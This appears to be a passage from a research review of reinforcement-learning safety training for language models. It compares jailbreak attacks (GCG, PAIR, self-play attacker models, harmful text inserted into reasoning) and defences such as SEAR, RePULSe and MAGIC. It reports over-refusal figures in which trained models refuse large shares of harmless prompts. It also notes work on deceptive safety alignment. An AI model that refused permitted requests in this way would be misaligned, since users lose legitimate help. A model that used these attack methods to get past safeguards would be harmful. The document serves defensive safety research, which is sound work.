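No ablation varied exploration alone, because changing the learning rate and the number of passes also changes what the model has learned about safety, reasoning and format. A cleaner test would start several RL runs from the same warmed-up model and change only the sampling temperature or an entropy bonus. Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS* project page also says that separate rewards for safety and helpfulness increase exploration, but the evidence is again the trade-off after training.

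Kim and colleagues think the varied model explored more helpful answers to harmless prompts, whereas the exploration argument is about harmful answers. If they are right, TARS may have gained mainly by learning when not to refuse.

Work on other reasoning tasks makes the proposed mechanism more plausible. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ordinary SFT sharply reduces entropy and restricts exploration in later RL, and that a version designed to preserve entropy led to better results after RL. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that standard GRPO quickly reduced entropy on mathematics problems, while adding an exploration term kept it higher and improved accuracy.

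### Rewarding harmful reasoning

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four existing reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, to see whether they explored harmful ideas. The reasoning mostly stayed safe, but when it was harmful, the final answer tended to be more harmful too. In the terms used above, π(z) was small for harmful reasoning but ρ(z) was large, which makes the models vulnerable to attacks that manipulate the reasoning.

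Their method, SEAR, trains the model to recover. On harmful prompts it rewards harmful reasoning and a safe answer:

r = min(h(z), 0.3) + 1 − h(y)

Here h(z) and h(y) are the harm scores of the reasoning and the answer, and the cap of 0.3 limits the incentive for extreme content. Giving this combined reward to the whole response made the reasoning more and more harmful, including on harmless prompts, and made the answers to those prompts less helpful. Kim and Kumar solved this by rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately, each on its own tokens.

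SEAR uses exploration more directly than TARS. Kim and Kumar started from a TARS warm-up because of its exploratory behaviour. In their early experiments, they also gave answers to harmful prompts an entropy bonus of 0.005 for the first 200 steps, then cut it to 0.001. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a 7-billion-parameter TARS model and was more robust to attacks. It also resisted attacks that insert harmful text into the reasoning. However, SEAR differs from TARS in its rewards as well as its exploration, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exploration.

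*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes encouraging the opposite kind of reasoning. The model would get a higher reward the earlier in its reasoning it recognises harmful intent, and no reward if it never does. This should leave less harmful text in the reasoning, but it would also give the model less practice at recovering from such text.

### RL against SFT on the same prompts

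Jia and colleagues were concerned that learning to reason can make a model less safe. On the deception category of AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, Qwen3-8B's safety score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.90 without reasoning and 0.71 with it. They compared ways to repair this loss of safety in models that could already reason.

Their SFT models imitated the responses in STAR-1, a safety dataset built with DeepSeek-R1. Their RL models generated their own responses to the same prompts, and a general reward model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. They used REINFORCE++ for RL, which, like GRPO, needs no critic. They also tested contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), which trains on pairs of safe and unsafe reasoning from another dataset.

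Besides AttaQ, the table shows AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests across 314 kinds of risk, and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
| with SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| with CPO | 0.59 | 0.41 | 41.7% |
| with RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |
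| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| with SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| with CPO | 0.79 | 0.55 | 68.3% |
| with RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

RL had the best safety scores on both models, although its lead over SFT on AttaQ was only 0.02 to 0.03. The bigger difference was that SFT was less reliable. SFT on another dataset, SafeChain, lowered Qwen3-8B's AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49. On Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model with a different architecture, SFT on STAR-1 added only 0.02, while RL added more than 0.05.

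Jia and colleagues suggest that STAR-1 suits models descended from DeepSeek-R1 because its responses resemble their own. RL avoids a mismatch between the training text and a model's own responses by training each model on its own outputs. This advantage doesn't depend on those outputs being especially varied. RL also uses a reward model, which has no equivalent in SFT.

The safety scores are also weak evidence about jailbreak robustness. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run targeted attacks. They also didn't use a benchmark for over-refusal, even though AIR-Bench counts a higher refusal rate as safer.

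### Entropy where the reasoning might turn

To see how training had changed the reasoning, Jia and colleagues looked at four words that often mark a change of direction: "wait", "hmm", "but" and "alternatively". They took passages containing these words from the original DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's responses. Then they fed the same passages to the original, SFT and RL models and calculated each model's next-token entropy at those words:

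| | Original model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AttaQ) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 3.12 | 2.73 | 3.00 |

Entropy is measured in bits. If only two tokens were possible, 0.24 bits would mean that the less likely one had a probability of about 4%, and 0.09 bits would mean about 1%. An entropy of 3 bits is equivalent to an even choice between eight tokens. RL reduced the model's entropy on harmful requests and left it almost unchanged on mathematics, while SFT reduced it on both.

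The measurements show a selective change, but Jia and colleagues go beyond them in concluding that RL suppresses unsafe exploration while preserving useful exploration. Each model was evaluated on text written by the original model, which a safer model might never write. The figures therefore show how certain the RL model would be at points in that text, rather than how varied its own reasoning is. They also cover only a few words, so they can't be compared with the response entropies that Shen and colleagues reported for whole answers.

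The low entropy may not have made the model safer, either. Before safety training, the model was already far more certain on harmful requests than on mathematics, yet it scored only 0.37 on AttaQ. SFT produced most of the same fall in entropy, from 0.24 to 0.12, and nearly the same AttaQ score as RL.

The explanation for mathematics has a similar gap. Jia and colleagues link SFT's lower entropy on AIME 2024 to weaker reasoning, but the SFT model scored slightly higher on that test than the original model. Its accuracy did fall on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 49.2% to 47.5%.

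### Exploring early and deciding late

A single training run could fit both accounts if the model explores widely early on and still ends up decisive. Suppose a model answers a certain prompt harmfully 20% of the time when RL begins and 0.1% of the time when it ends. At the start, 83% of groups of eight answers contain both safe and harmful ones, so training has plenty to correct. By the end, under 1% do. The entropy of the choice between complying and refusing falls from 0.72 bits to 0.01.

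Neither study followed a model through this whole process. Kim and colleagues showed that the choice of warm-up affects the trade-off between safety and over-refusal after RL. They interpret this as an effect of exploration, but they didn't measure entropy on harmful requests after RL. Jia and colleagues measured entropy after RL but not how much their model explored during it. The two studies also started from different models. One used a model that had just learned to reason from a few thousand examples, while the other used established reasoning models that went into RL without a safety warm-up.

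To connect the two findings, researchers would need to record how varied the answers to harmful prompts are throughout training, change only that variety, and then attack the trained models with many samples per prompt. They would need to measure entropy on harmful prompts separately from entropy on other tasks, because an average over both could stay high if answers to math problems remained varied, even if the model had become almost certain to refuse harmful requests.

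### Choosing prompts that still cause mistakes

Choosing prompts by how well the model already handles them can also give training a useful signal without making the model more random. Before RL, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, sample and score several responses to each candidate prompt. They discard the easiest tenth of the prompts, on which the model nearly always succeeds, and favour those of middling difficulty. When they picked prompts at random instead, training failed to converge.

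Selecting prompts could work because some prompts produce mixed groups, with both safe and harmful responses, far more often than others. SAVeR² uses groups of four responses, so with a simple safe-or-harmful reward, a group would be mixed 3.9% of the time if ρ were 1% and 87.5% of the time if ρ were 50%. The actual rewards are graded, so even a group of safe answers can provide some signal. However, a prompt with a ρ of 1% will usually look solved after a few samples, so this method may discard prompts on which an attacker would succeed only after many attempts.

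The warm-up in SAVeR² also has a different purpose from the one in TARS. It uses 100 prompts to teach a fixed routine: assess the request, identify the harmful intent, explain it, refuse and suggest something safer. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average reward was 0.75 with the warm-up and 0.42 without it after 20 steps of RL, and 0.89 and 0.72 after 100 steps. A warm-up can therefore help RL by giving the model a structure to follow, which is another possible explanation for the TARS result. But the size of the effect is puzzling, because the settings Sun and colleagues list amount to a single update.

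They also trained TARS and plain GRPO with a single safety reward for comparison. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| | TARS | GRPO | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSR on StrongREJECT with PAIR | 92.7% | 94.6% | 100% |
| DSR on WildJailbreak | 78.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Safe answers on Beyond Safe Answers | 92.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Sound safety reasoning on the same prompts | 29.4% | 27.3% | 77.9% |

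SAVeR² did best overall, but TARS may have performed below its potential in someone else's set-up. TARS's DSR on WildJailbreak was 87.6% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 78.0% on a 7-billion one and 97.6% on a 14-billion one, with no obvious reason for the drop at 7 billion.

The last two rows matter more for the debate about exploration. With plain GRPO, the model answered safely almost 99% of the time, but its reasoning dealt properly with the risk in only 27% of cases. A model can evidently learn to refuse without working out why, which fits Kim and Kumar's finding that reasoning models seldom explore harmful ideas. SAVeR² separately rewards identifying the risk, so its higher reasoning score is unsurprising and can't be credited to wider exploration.

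Sun and colleagues did not measure entropy either. They compared the trained model's token probabilities with the original's and found a large difference throughout its responses to harmful prompts and a small one on general tasks. This resembles the selective change that Jia and colleagues saw, but it doesn't show whether the probabilities became more concentrated.

The safety scores in the table are for a version of SAVeR² trained without harmless prompts that look dangerous. This version refused 48% of such prompts on average across three benchmarks, compared with 5% for the original model. Adding such prompts to training cut over-refusal to 22% but lowered the average safety score on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak from 99% to 96%.

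## Training against a wider set of unsafe answers

A developer can collect harmful answers first and then train against them, instead of waiting for them to turn up during RL. Hajra and colleagues did this using the sampling methods from their attack experiments. This directly tested whether safety training works better when it covers a wider range of the harmful answers a model can give.

They collected harmful answers in three ways, with 64 answers per request each time: ordinary sampling, diverse beam search and their own method of selecting for semantic diversity. Each set then supplied the negative examples for a separate GRPO run, with the model's refusals as positive examples. Training ran for 25 epochs (passes through the data) with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They tested the results by sampling 64 ordinary answers per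 request:

| Source of the harmful answers | ASR@64 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.75 | |
| Ordinary sampling | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Diverse beam search | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Selected for diversity | 0.24 | 0.51 |

The paper says the diverse set has an advantage of 33% and 41%, based on the ASRs that remained after training (0.24, compared with 0.36 and 0.41). Ordinary sampling lowered the ASR from 0.75 to 0.36, which is about three quarters of the reduction achieved with the diverse set.

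The selected answers seem to have been more varied. Hajra and colleagues measured the variety of harmful answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an embedding model that played no part in the selection. On AdvBench, the average cosine distance between harmful answers to the same request was 0.47 for the selected answers, 0.31 for ordinary sampling and 0.24 for beam search. On the other three models, ordinary sampling sometimes gave more varied wording, but the selected answers were always further apart in meaning. Some of this variety is probably noise, since one of the published examples is partly gibberish.

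### Why coverage could help

Penalising one harmful answer can shift some of its probability to other harmful answers. Suppose a model refuses a request 90% of the time, gives a common kind of harmful answer 8% of the time and a rare kind 2% of the time. If training eliminates only the common kind and the other responses keep their relative proportions, the rare kind rises to 2.2%. Someone who asks 64 times still has a 76% chance of getting the rare kind at least once.

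In practice, penalising an answer usually makes similar answers less likely too. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO*, turn this into an argument for choosing negatives that are spread out. They assume that if training reduces an answer's probability to zero, any answer at embedding distance d from it can have a probability of at most L·d, where L is a constant. The best k negatives are then the ones that minimise

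Σ exp(r̄ − r_i) · d_i

where r_i is the reward of answer i, r̄ is the average reward and d_i is the distance from answer i to the nearest negative. The sum is large when bad answers are far from every negative.

For example, the bad answers might form two clusters, with answers 0.1 apart within a cluster and 1 apart across clusters. Two negatives from one cluster would leave answers in the other with a limit of L, while one negative from each would lower the limit to 0.1L for all of them. The assumption also applies to every good answer except the best one, so a harmless answer that resembled a harmful one would lose probability too.

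Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on helpfulness. They sampled 32 answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used the best as the positive example and compared ways of choosing the negatives. Taking the worst answer from each of k clusters beat taking the k worst answers overall, by 39.4% to 35.3% on Arena-Hard and by 52.4% to 50.8% on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench the two were practically equal. The theoretically optimal method did slightly worse than simple clustering on all three benchmarks, so the theory is at best a rough guide. Still, the comparison between the first two methods is cleaner than the one in Hajra and colleagues' experiment, because both used the same number of negatives.

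### Diversity or quantity?

Hajra and colleagues don't report how many harmful answers each of their training sets contained. Selecting for diversity finds harmful answers to more requests than ordinary sampling does, and usually more of them per request. The resulting model may have been safer simply because it was trained on more negative examples.

They also don't name the model or the requests, which matters for interpreting the result. The starting ASR of 0.75 matches two of the combinations in their attack experiments:

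| Requests with at least one harmful answer | Ordinary sampling | Beam search | Selected for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AdvBench | 75% | 88% | 97% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat on MaliciousInstruct | 75% | 37% | 99% |

The Qwen combination is more likely, because Hajra and colleagues used it for several other follow-up tests. If so, beam search supplied harmful answers to more requests than ordinary sampling but led to a slightly less safe model. That would suggest that diversity helps, since the beam-search answers were the least varied. With the Llama combination, the sets that covered more requests also led to safer models, so coverage could explain the result without diversity among the answers to each request.

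The differences are also small enough for chance to matter. If the test used 100 requests, like the paper's other experiments, ordinary sampling differed from beam search by only five requests and from the diverse set by 12. Two equally safe models would differ by 12 or more about 6% of the time, treating the two tests as independent. That figure leaves out the variation between training runs, which is unknown because the paper doesn't state how many runs there were.

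*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) gives some reason to worry about the quantity of data. It varied the number of topics and attack styles in DPO training and found that the volume of data affected robustness more than its variety. However, that experiment varied the requests, while Hajra and colleagues varied the answers.

Variety can even be harmful when it comes from other models. *More is Less* (2025) compared sources of answers for DPO safety training. Models had the lowest ASR when both the preferred and the rejected answers were their own, ranked by a reward model. Including answers from several other models gave a higher ASR. The paper's explanation is that training works best on text close to what the model would write anyway. Hajra and colleagues' negatives meet this condition, because they all came from the target model and the selection favours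 answers that the model considers likely.

For a fairer test, researchers could take the harmful answers for two training runs from the same large pool. Both runs would use the same number of answers per request, but one set would be picked at random and the other picked to make the answers as different from each other as possible. Hajra and colleagues already had suitable pools, since their 1,024 ordinary answers per request from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct included at least one harmful answer for 98% of the AdvBench requests.

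### New requests and over-refusal

Neither the description of the experiment nor the appendices mention separate training and test requests. If they were the same, the model could have learned to refuse those particular requests, especially after 25 passes through the data. The experiment also didn't test for over-refusal, a serious gap because all the positive examples were refusals. *CHASE* (2026), which follows GRPO safety training with SFT on the model's own refusals, makes a third of the SFT data helpful answers to harmless prompts to counteract over-refusal.

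Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) did run these checks on a similar kind of training in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. Their training data contained 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, each with one harmful answer and one refusal, and 1,000 harmless conversations. They tested the models on 100 other HarmBench requests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The undefended model was trained only on the harmless conversations, and SFT added the refusals. Safe Unlearning and circuit breakers also used the harmful answers, the first to lower their probability and the second to disrupt the activations behind them.

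| | Undefended | SFT | Safe Unlearning | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, hand-written jailbreaks | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| ASR, GCG | 73% | 68% | 4% | 3% |
| ASR, PAIR | 80% | 69% | 15% | 7% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 4.0% | 4.4% | 29.6% | 5.2% |

Training against harmful answers protected the model on requests that were not in its training data, while training on refusals alone did little. This supports the basic approach of Hajra and colleagues, but it weakens the case for covering a wide range of harmful answers, because one harmful answer per request was enough, even though a different model had written it.

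Zhang, Yang and colleagues think the protection spreads because harmful answers have a lot in common. They often share steps and opening phrases, and the model's internal representations of them cluster separately from those of harmless answers. If that is right, penalising a few harmful answers affects many others, and a second or third answer to the same request may add little. However, the 100 training requests covered a wide range of subjects. Many of the remaining failures involved open-ended requests, such as a post arguing that disabled people are a burden on the economy. People can write such posts in many unrelated ways, so penalising a wider variety of answers might help most with these requests.

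Safe Unlearning and circuit breakers gave similar protection, but the model refused almost 30% of the harmless questions after training with one method and about 5% after training with the other. Training on Hajra and colleagues' most diverse set could have produced a model that refuses many harmless questions or one that refuses few.

### Stronger attacks

Hajra and colleagues tested their trained models only with ordinary sampling, not with their own more effective selection method. More attempts could also change the results. A model with an ASR@64 of 24% could have an ASR anywhere from 24% to 98.8% after 1,024 ordinary attempts, depending on how ρ varies between requests. For the model trained on ordinary samples, the range is 36% to 99.9%.

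In their sampling experiments, Hajra and colleagues added a fixed random suffix to every request to make the answers more varied, but they didn't optimise it to break the model. A low ASR in such a test is therefore little evidence that a model can resist prompts an attacker has optimised. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) shows the difference with a deliberately easy task, where the only forbidden output is the word "purple". A rule can detect that word perfectly, so the judge makes no mistakes. Fine-tuning worked well on ordinary prompts. GCG needed longer suffixes and more steps against the fine-tuned models, but it still reliably broke them.

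Zhang, Yang and colleagues report more encouraging results against GCG, but they measured the share of unsafe responses and didn't sample many answers to each attack prompt. Combining optimised prompts with repeated sampling would be a harder test than using either alone.

### Searching for harmful answers during training

Hajra and colleagues collected the negatives before training, so their experiment doesn't test exploration during RL. The stored answers reflect what the model would have said before training. As those answers become less likely, the model may start giving others, which a fixed set can't include. But stored negatives avoid the shortage of mixed groups, because the trainer can always pair a harmful answer with a refusal.

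Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, keep the search going throughout training. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find bad answers that the first model could still give. The second model aims for the distribution

σ(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(−b · r(y))

where π is the model in its current state, r is the reward and b sets how strongly the search favours bad answers. The first model trains with ordinary RL on its own answers and with an extra penalty on the answers from the search.

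Suppose the first model refuses 99% of the time, gives one kind of harmful answer 0.9% of the time and another 0.1%. With a reward of 1 for refusals, 0 for harmful answers and b = 5, a perfect search would return a harmful answer 60% of the time, including the rarer kind 6% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one answer of the rarer kind in eight samples would be 39%, compared with 0.8% in ordinary RL.

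Zhao and colleagues train the second model with a form of the KL divergence that penalises it for missing any kind of bad answer, because they want it to cover as many kinds as possible. In a toy experiment with two-token outputs, they could calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. Ordinary RL reduced that probability quickly and then made little further progress, while RePULSe reduced it much further with almost the same average reward.

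They also trained two small chat models, with 135 million and about a billion parameters, and tested them on prompts not in the training data. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of very bad answers than the alternatives did, although it made half as many updates to each chat model. It also did better than an alternative that used the same penalty but looked for bad answers only among the chat model's own samples, which suggests that RePULSe's search for bad answers was useful.

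Zhao and colleagues' experiment is better evidence than Hajra and colleagues' in some respects, since it included new prompts and five to ten runs per setting. It also included an adversarial test, with GCG suffixes for ten prompts and 1,000 answers to each. RePULSe appeared to lower the attack success rate, but ten prompts is very few. Zhao and colleagues used the same reward model to guide training and to judge which answers were bad, and the answers were at most 100 tokens long. They also did not compare their search with one that found as many bad answers of fewer kinds, so the benefit of variety remains unclear.

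RePULSe shows that a second model can do the exploring, searching widely for harmful answers while the model that users will query becomes steadily less likely to give them. The developer then has to keep the second model secure, because it is trained to produce harmful output. Zhao and colleagues expect the search to be harder when the model that users will query is already fairly safe, since harmful answers may then be too rare for the second model to learn from.

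## Training against more varied attacks

A developer can also vary the prompts by training the model against an attacker model. The attacker rewrites requests to get harmful answers from the defender, and the defender learns to answer them safely. The attacker then does much of the exploring. If a rewrite raises ρ from 1% to 20%, the share of mixed GRPO groups rises from 4% to 59% with four answers per group, without the defender becoming any more random.

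One effective style of rewriting could be enough to produce this signal. The argument for varied attacks is that a defender trained against one style may fail against others.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that first appeared in June 2025 and trains a single model to play both attacker and defender. In each round, the model first acts as the attacker and rewrites a plain request, either to make a harmful one harder to recognise or to make a harmless one look suspicious. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender, and RL updates its weights using the rewards from both roles.

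The WildGuard classifier checks whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. The defender gains reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and loses reward for doing the reverse. The attacker's rewards are the opposite, plus a bonus for keeping the intent of the original request. Training includes harmless requests because the defender could otherwise win by refusing everything.

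Both roles reason before they answer, and neither sees the other's reasoning, so the attacker can plan a disguise without revealing it in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender is safe on every prompt if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If some prompt still got a harmful answer, the attacker could send that prompt every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. The proof doesn't require varied attacks, since one successful prompt is enough to rule out an equilibrium. Variety could still help training get closer to an equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't show that training will reach one.

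### What the 17.33% measures

Liu and colleagues report that self-play made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 17.33% more robust than training the defender alone. This is a relative improvement. The relative changes in the 11 published safety and compliance scores average 17.25%, and more than half of that comes from one benchmark where the attack success rate fell from 0.3% to zero. Without that benchmark, the average is 9%. In absolute terms, the 11 scores improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points.

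Self-play lowered ASR from 50.5% to 37.2% on the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak, a larger improvement than the average. WildJailbreak also supplied the plain requests used in training. On DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts that people have shared online, ASR was 10.4% without self-play and 10.6% with it.

Both models in this comparison also had extra SFT to preserve their conversational ability. Self-play made a bigger difference without it. The table shows results on WildJailbreak, which also includes harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks:

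| | Qwen2.5-14B: ASR | Qwen2.5-14B: harmless prompts answered | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 99.2% | 67.5% | 98.4% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 98.3% | 34.5% | 95.2% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 14.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-play without hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 2.4% | 52.8% |
| Defender only, with SFT | 50.5% | 98.8% | 25.9% | 94.1% |
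| Self-play with SFT | 37.2% | 96.9% | 21.4% | 93.6% |

The comparison says little about variety, though. Liu and colleagues describe the defender-only model as trained on static attacks, but the only RL prompts they list are plain harmful and harmless requests, half of which the attacker rewrites during self-play. The defender-only model therefore seems to have trained without any jailbreak-style prompts. Its higher ASR suggests that practising on rewritten requests helps, but not that varied rewrites help more than similar ones. (Self-play also used 50% more training samples, although these may simply be the attacker's turns.)

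The version without hidden reasoning is more informative, because its attacks were the least varied that Liu and colleagues measured. If variety were essential, its defender should have been the easiest to jailbreak. On Qwen2.5-14B, it was slightly easier to jailbreak on this test than the defender with reasoning. On Llama, it was much harder to jailbreak, but it also refused almost half of the harmless prompts. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the defender lost its reasoning too.

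### Why attacks become repetitive

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacks became steadily more alike, even for requests on different subjects. Only about 60% of the rewrites kept the intent of the original request.

The researchers measured how varied the attacks were in wording with Self-BLEU and in meaning with SBERT embeddings. Self-play attacks were 17.8% more diverse by the embedding measure than those of the attacker trained alone. The 17.33% figure is a separate result about the defender.

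They also had GPT-4o assign each of about 250 attacks per method to one of 35 tactics. The attacker trained alone used one tactic, putting the request in a detailed context, in 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%. The entropy H of the distribution over tactics was 0.90 bits for the attacker trained alone and 2.20 bits for self-play, equivalent to 1.9 and 4.6 equally common tactics (2^H).

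The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty helps explain the collapse. Liu and colleagues set the penalty coefficient, β, to 0.01. If one attack earns an average of 0.1 more reward than another against a fixed defender, the optimum multiplies its probability relative to the other attack by exp(10), or about 22,000. When the defender is also learning, it gets better at resisting the common attack, so the attacker has a reason to switch.

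Self-play seems to preserve variety more than create it. On a Llama model with its safety training removed, the embedding-based diversity score rose only 4%, from 0.832 before training to 0.866 after self-play. Liu and colleagues also found that the original model's perplexity was much higher on the trained attacker's prompts, which they interpret as evidence of new strategies, though odd wording alone can also raise perplexity.

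### A separate attacker

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) use separate models for the attacker and defender instead of one model for both. They argue that playing both roles pulls the same weights in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues' own results give this some support. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct played both roles, it refused to write the attack about 25% of the time, compared with 0.1% or less for the Qwen models. Using a separate attacker also means the released defender hasn't been trained to write jailbreaks.

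MAGIC first trains the attacker with SFT on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker and defender then take turns training with GRPO while the other stays fixed. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ASR on WildJailbreak was 70.1% originally, 44.2% after Self-RedTeam and 19.8% after MAGIC, as judged by Qwen3Guard, which had also provided MAGIC's training rewards. With GPT-4o as the judge and five automated attack methods on HarmBench, the average ASRs were 55%, 38% and 30%, respectively.

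MAGIC is therefore probably more robust than Self-RedTeam, but its separate attacker may not be the reason. The methods also use different reward models and RL algorithms, and MAGIC's defender does not have to reason before it answers. Neither method holds up well against repeated attempts. When an attacker could try ten multi-turn strategies per request, at least one worked for 94.9% of requests against the original model, 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC.

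Wen and colleagues also changed the attacker while keeping the rest of their method. These are the WildJailbreak results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Attacker during training | ASR | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain requests only | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Fixed after SFT | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Learning, without SFT | 8.0% | 87.6% |
| Learning, after SFT (MAGIC) | 19.8% | 96.8% |

The full method had the highest ASR of the four but answered the most harmless prompts. The model trained without an attacker refused half of the harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, yet answered 99.6% of the ordinary harmless questions in XSTest. It had apparently learned to treat the style of a jailbreak as a reason to refuse. (The paper's appendix gives this model an ASR of 2.4% instead of 12.7%, which would make the contrast even stronger.)

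Liu and colleagues got almost the opposite result when they trained the same model on plain requests from the same dataset. Their defender-only version had an ASR of 59.4% and answered 98.5% of the harmless prompts. Wen and colleagues used a higher learning rate and no KL penalty, which may have pushed their model much further towards refusal. Adding an attacker lowered ASR in Liu and colleagues' study and mostly reduced over-refusal in Wen and colleagues' study. Reporting only one of these measures could easily misrepresent the effect of varied attacks.

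The attackers in MAGIC also differed in how varied their attacks were. Without SFT, the attacker increasingly relied on a few strategies, even though it was learning alongside the defender. After SFT on the rewriting examples, RL led to a broader mix, including strategies that were rare or absent in those examples. So an adapting defender doesn't guarantee varied attacks, and the attacker's starting point matters. The defender trained against the less varied attacker had lower ASR and higher over-refusal, but that attacker also wrote weaker attacks, so variety may not explain the difference.

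Wen and colleagues also have a stronger theorem. They point out that Liu and colleagues' result guarantees only that the average reward on each prompt is not negative. If a safe answer earns 1 and a harmful one −1, a defender with ρ = 50% meets that condition. Wen and colleagues instead assume the defender gives the best possible response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender could give must then be safe, so ρ is zero. This would fully satisfy the tail argument, but the theorem assumes a perfect defender, which training on a finite number of attacks can't ensure.

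### Rewarding new attacks

Also rewarding the attacker for novelty can prevent repetitive attacks, even when the defender is fixed. Curiosity-driven red teaming, an earlier method, bases this reward on a new attack's average similarity to all previous ones. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) shows that the reward becomes less useful as the number of previous attacks grows.

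For example, suppose the attacker has written 1,000 prompts and finds a new one whose similarity to each of them is 0.1. After ten copies of the new prompt, an eleventh would have an average similarity of only 0.109 to all the earlier prompts, so the attacker could keep repeating it with almost no penalty. DiveR-CT compares each prompt with only its k nearest neighbours. With k = 10, the eleventh copy would have an average similarity of 1 and receive the lowest possible novelty reward.

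DiveR-CT also sets a target for how unsafe the defender's answers should be on average, instead of rewarding attacks for being as harmful as possible. It adjusts the weight on this target during training. Once the attacks meet the target, training can focus on making them more varied.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues report that safety tuning on DiveR-CT's prompts produced more robust models than tuning on prompts from less diverse methods. This supports training on varied attacks more directly than the self-play results do, because those compare attacks with plain requests rather than with other attacks. But prompts from different methods can also differ in how harmful, fluent or realistic they are, and any of these differences could affect what the defender learns.

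### Variety against volume

The main contrary evidence comes from *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, the 2025 DPO study that found the amount of data mattered more than its variety. The researchers collected 2,949 dangerous requests and combined them with jailbreak templates. They kept the prompts that the model to be trained answered unsafely, and paired each unsafe answer with a safe one from another model. They then trained four Llama and Qwen models on one to six topics and one to 12 attack styles, and tested them on topics and styles left out of the training data.

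More variety lowered ASR in some cases, but not significantly. By contrast, training on the full dataset reduced ASR by 10 to 30 percentage points, and for three of the four models most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples. The researchers conclude that a variety of topics and styles helps but isn't fundamental.

The held-out topics and styles make this a good test of whether robustness transfers. If a model trained on one style resists unfamiliar styles almost as well as a model trained on 12, the styles probably have a lot in common. But the number of styles is a crude measure of variety. Each style is a template that can be applied to any request, and 12 templates may produce less varied attacks than an attacker that rewrites every request separately. More data also means more updates, so part of the effect of data volume could come from longer training.

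Training on more data made some models refuse more prompts that were harmless but looked suspicious. Llama-3.1-70B's refusal rate on these prompts rose above 20% with close to 4,000 examples. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of them and 70% of a harder set.

### Comparing fixed data with online RL

The DPO result doesn't necessarily apply to self-play. Every DPO pair contains an unsafe answer that the original model gave, so even a repetitive dataset starts with thousands of useful examples. In online RL, an attack stops being useful once the defender reliably resists it, and the defender would learn almost nothing about safety from 10,000 more versions of it. Variety could therefore matter more in online RL, because varied attacks supply the useful examples that a DPO dataset contains from the start.

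The two kinds of study also vary different things. The DPO researchers changed the number of topics and styles, while Liu and colleagues changed whether the defender faced an attacker, which affected the difficulty and timing of the prompts as well as their variety. Both results could be right if adaptive attacks help mainly by staying difficult.

One way to separate these explanations is to save all the attacks from a self-play run and use them to train new defenders from the same starting model. One defender would train with RL on a varied selection, and another would train with RL on the same number of attacks that are similar to one another, with both sets succeeding equally often against the starting model. A third could train on the varied selection with DPO. If variety helped in RL but not in DPO, the training method would probably be the reason.

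### Varied disturbances inside the model

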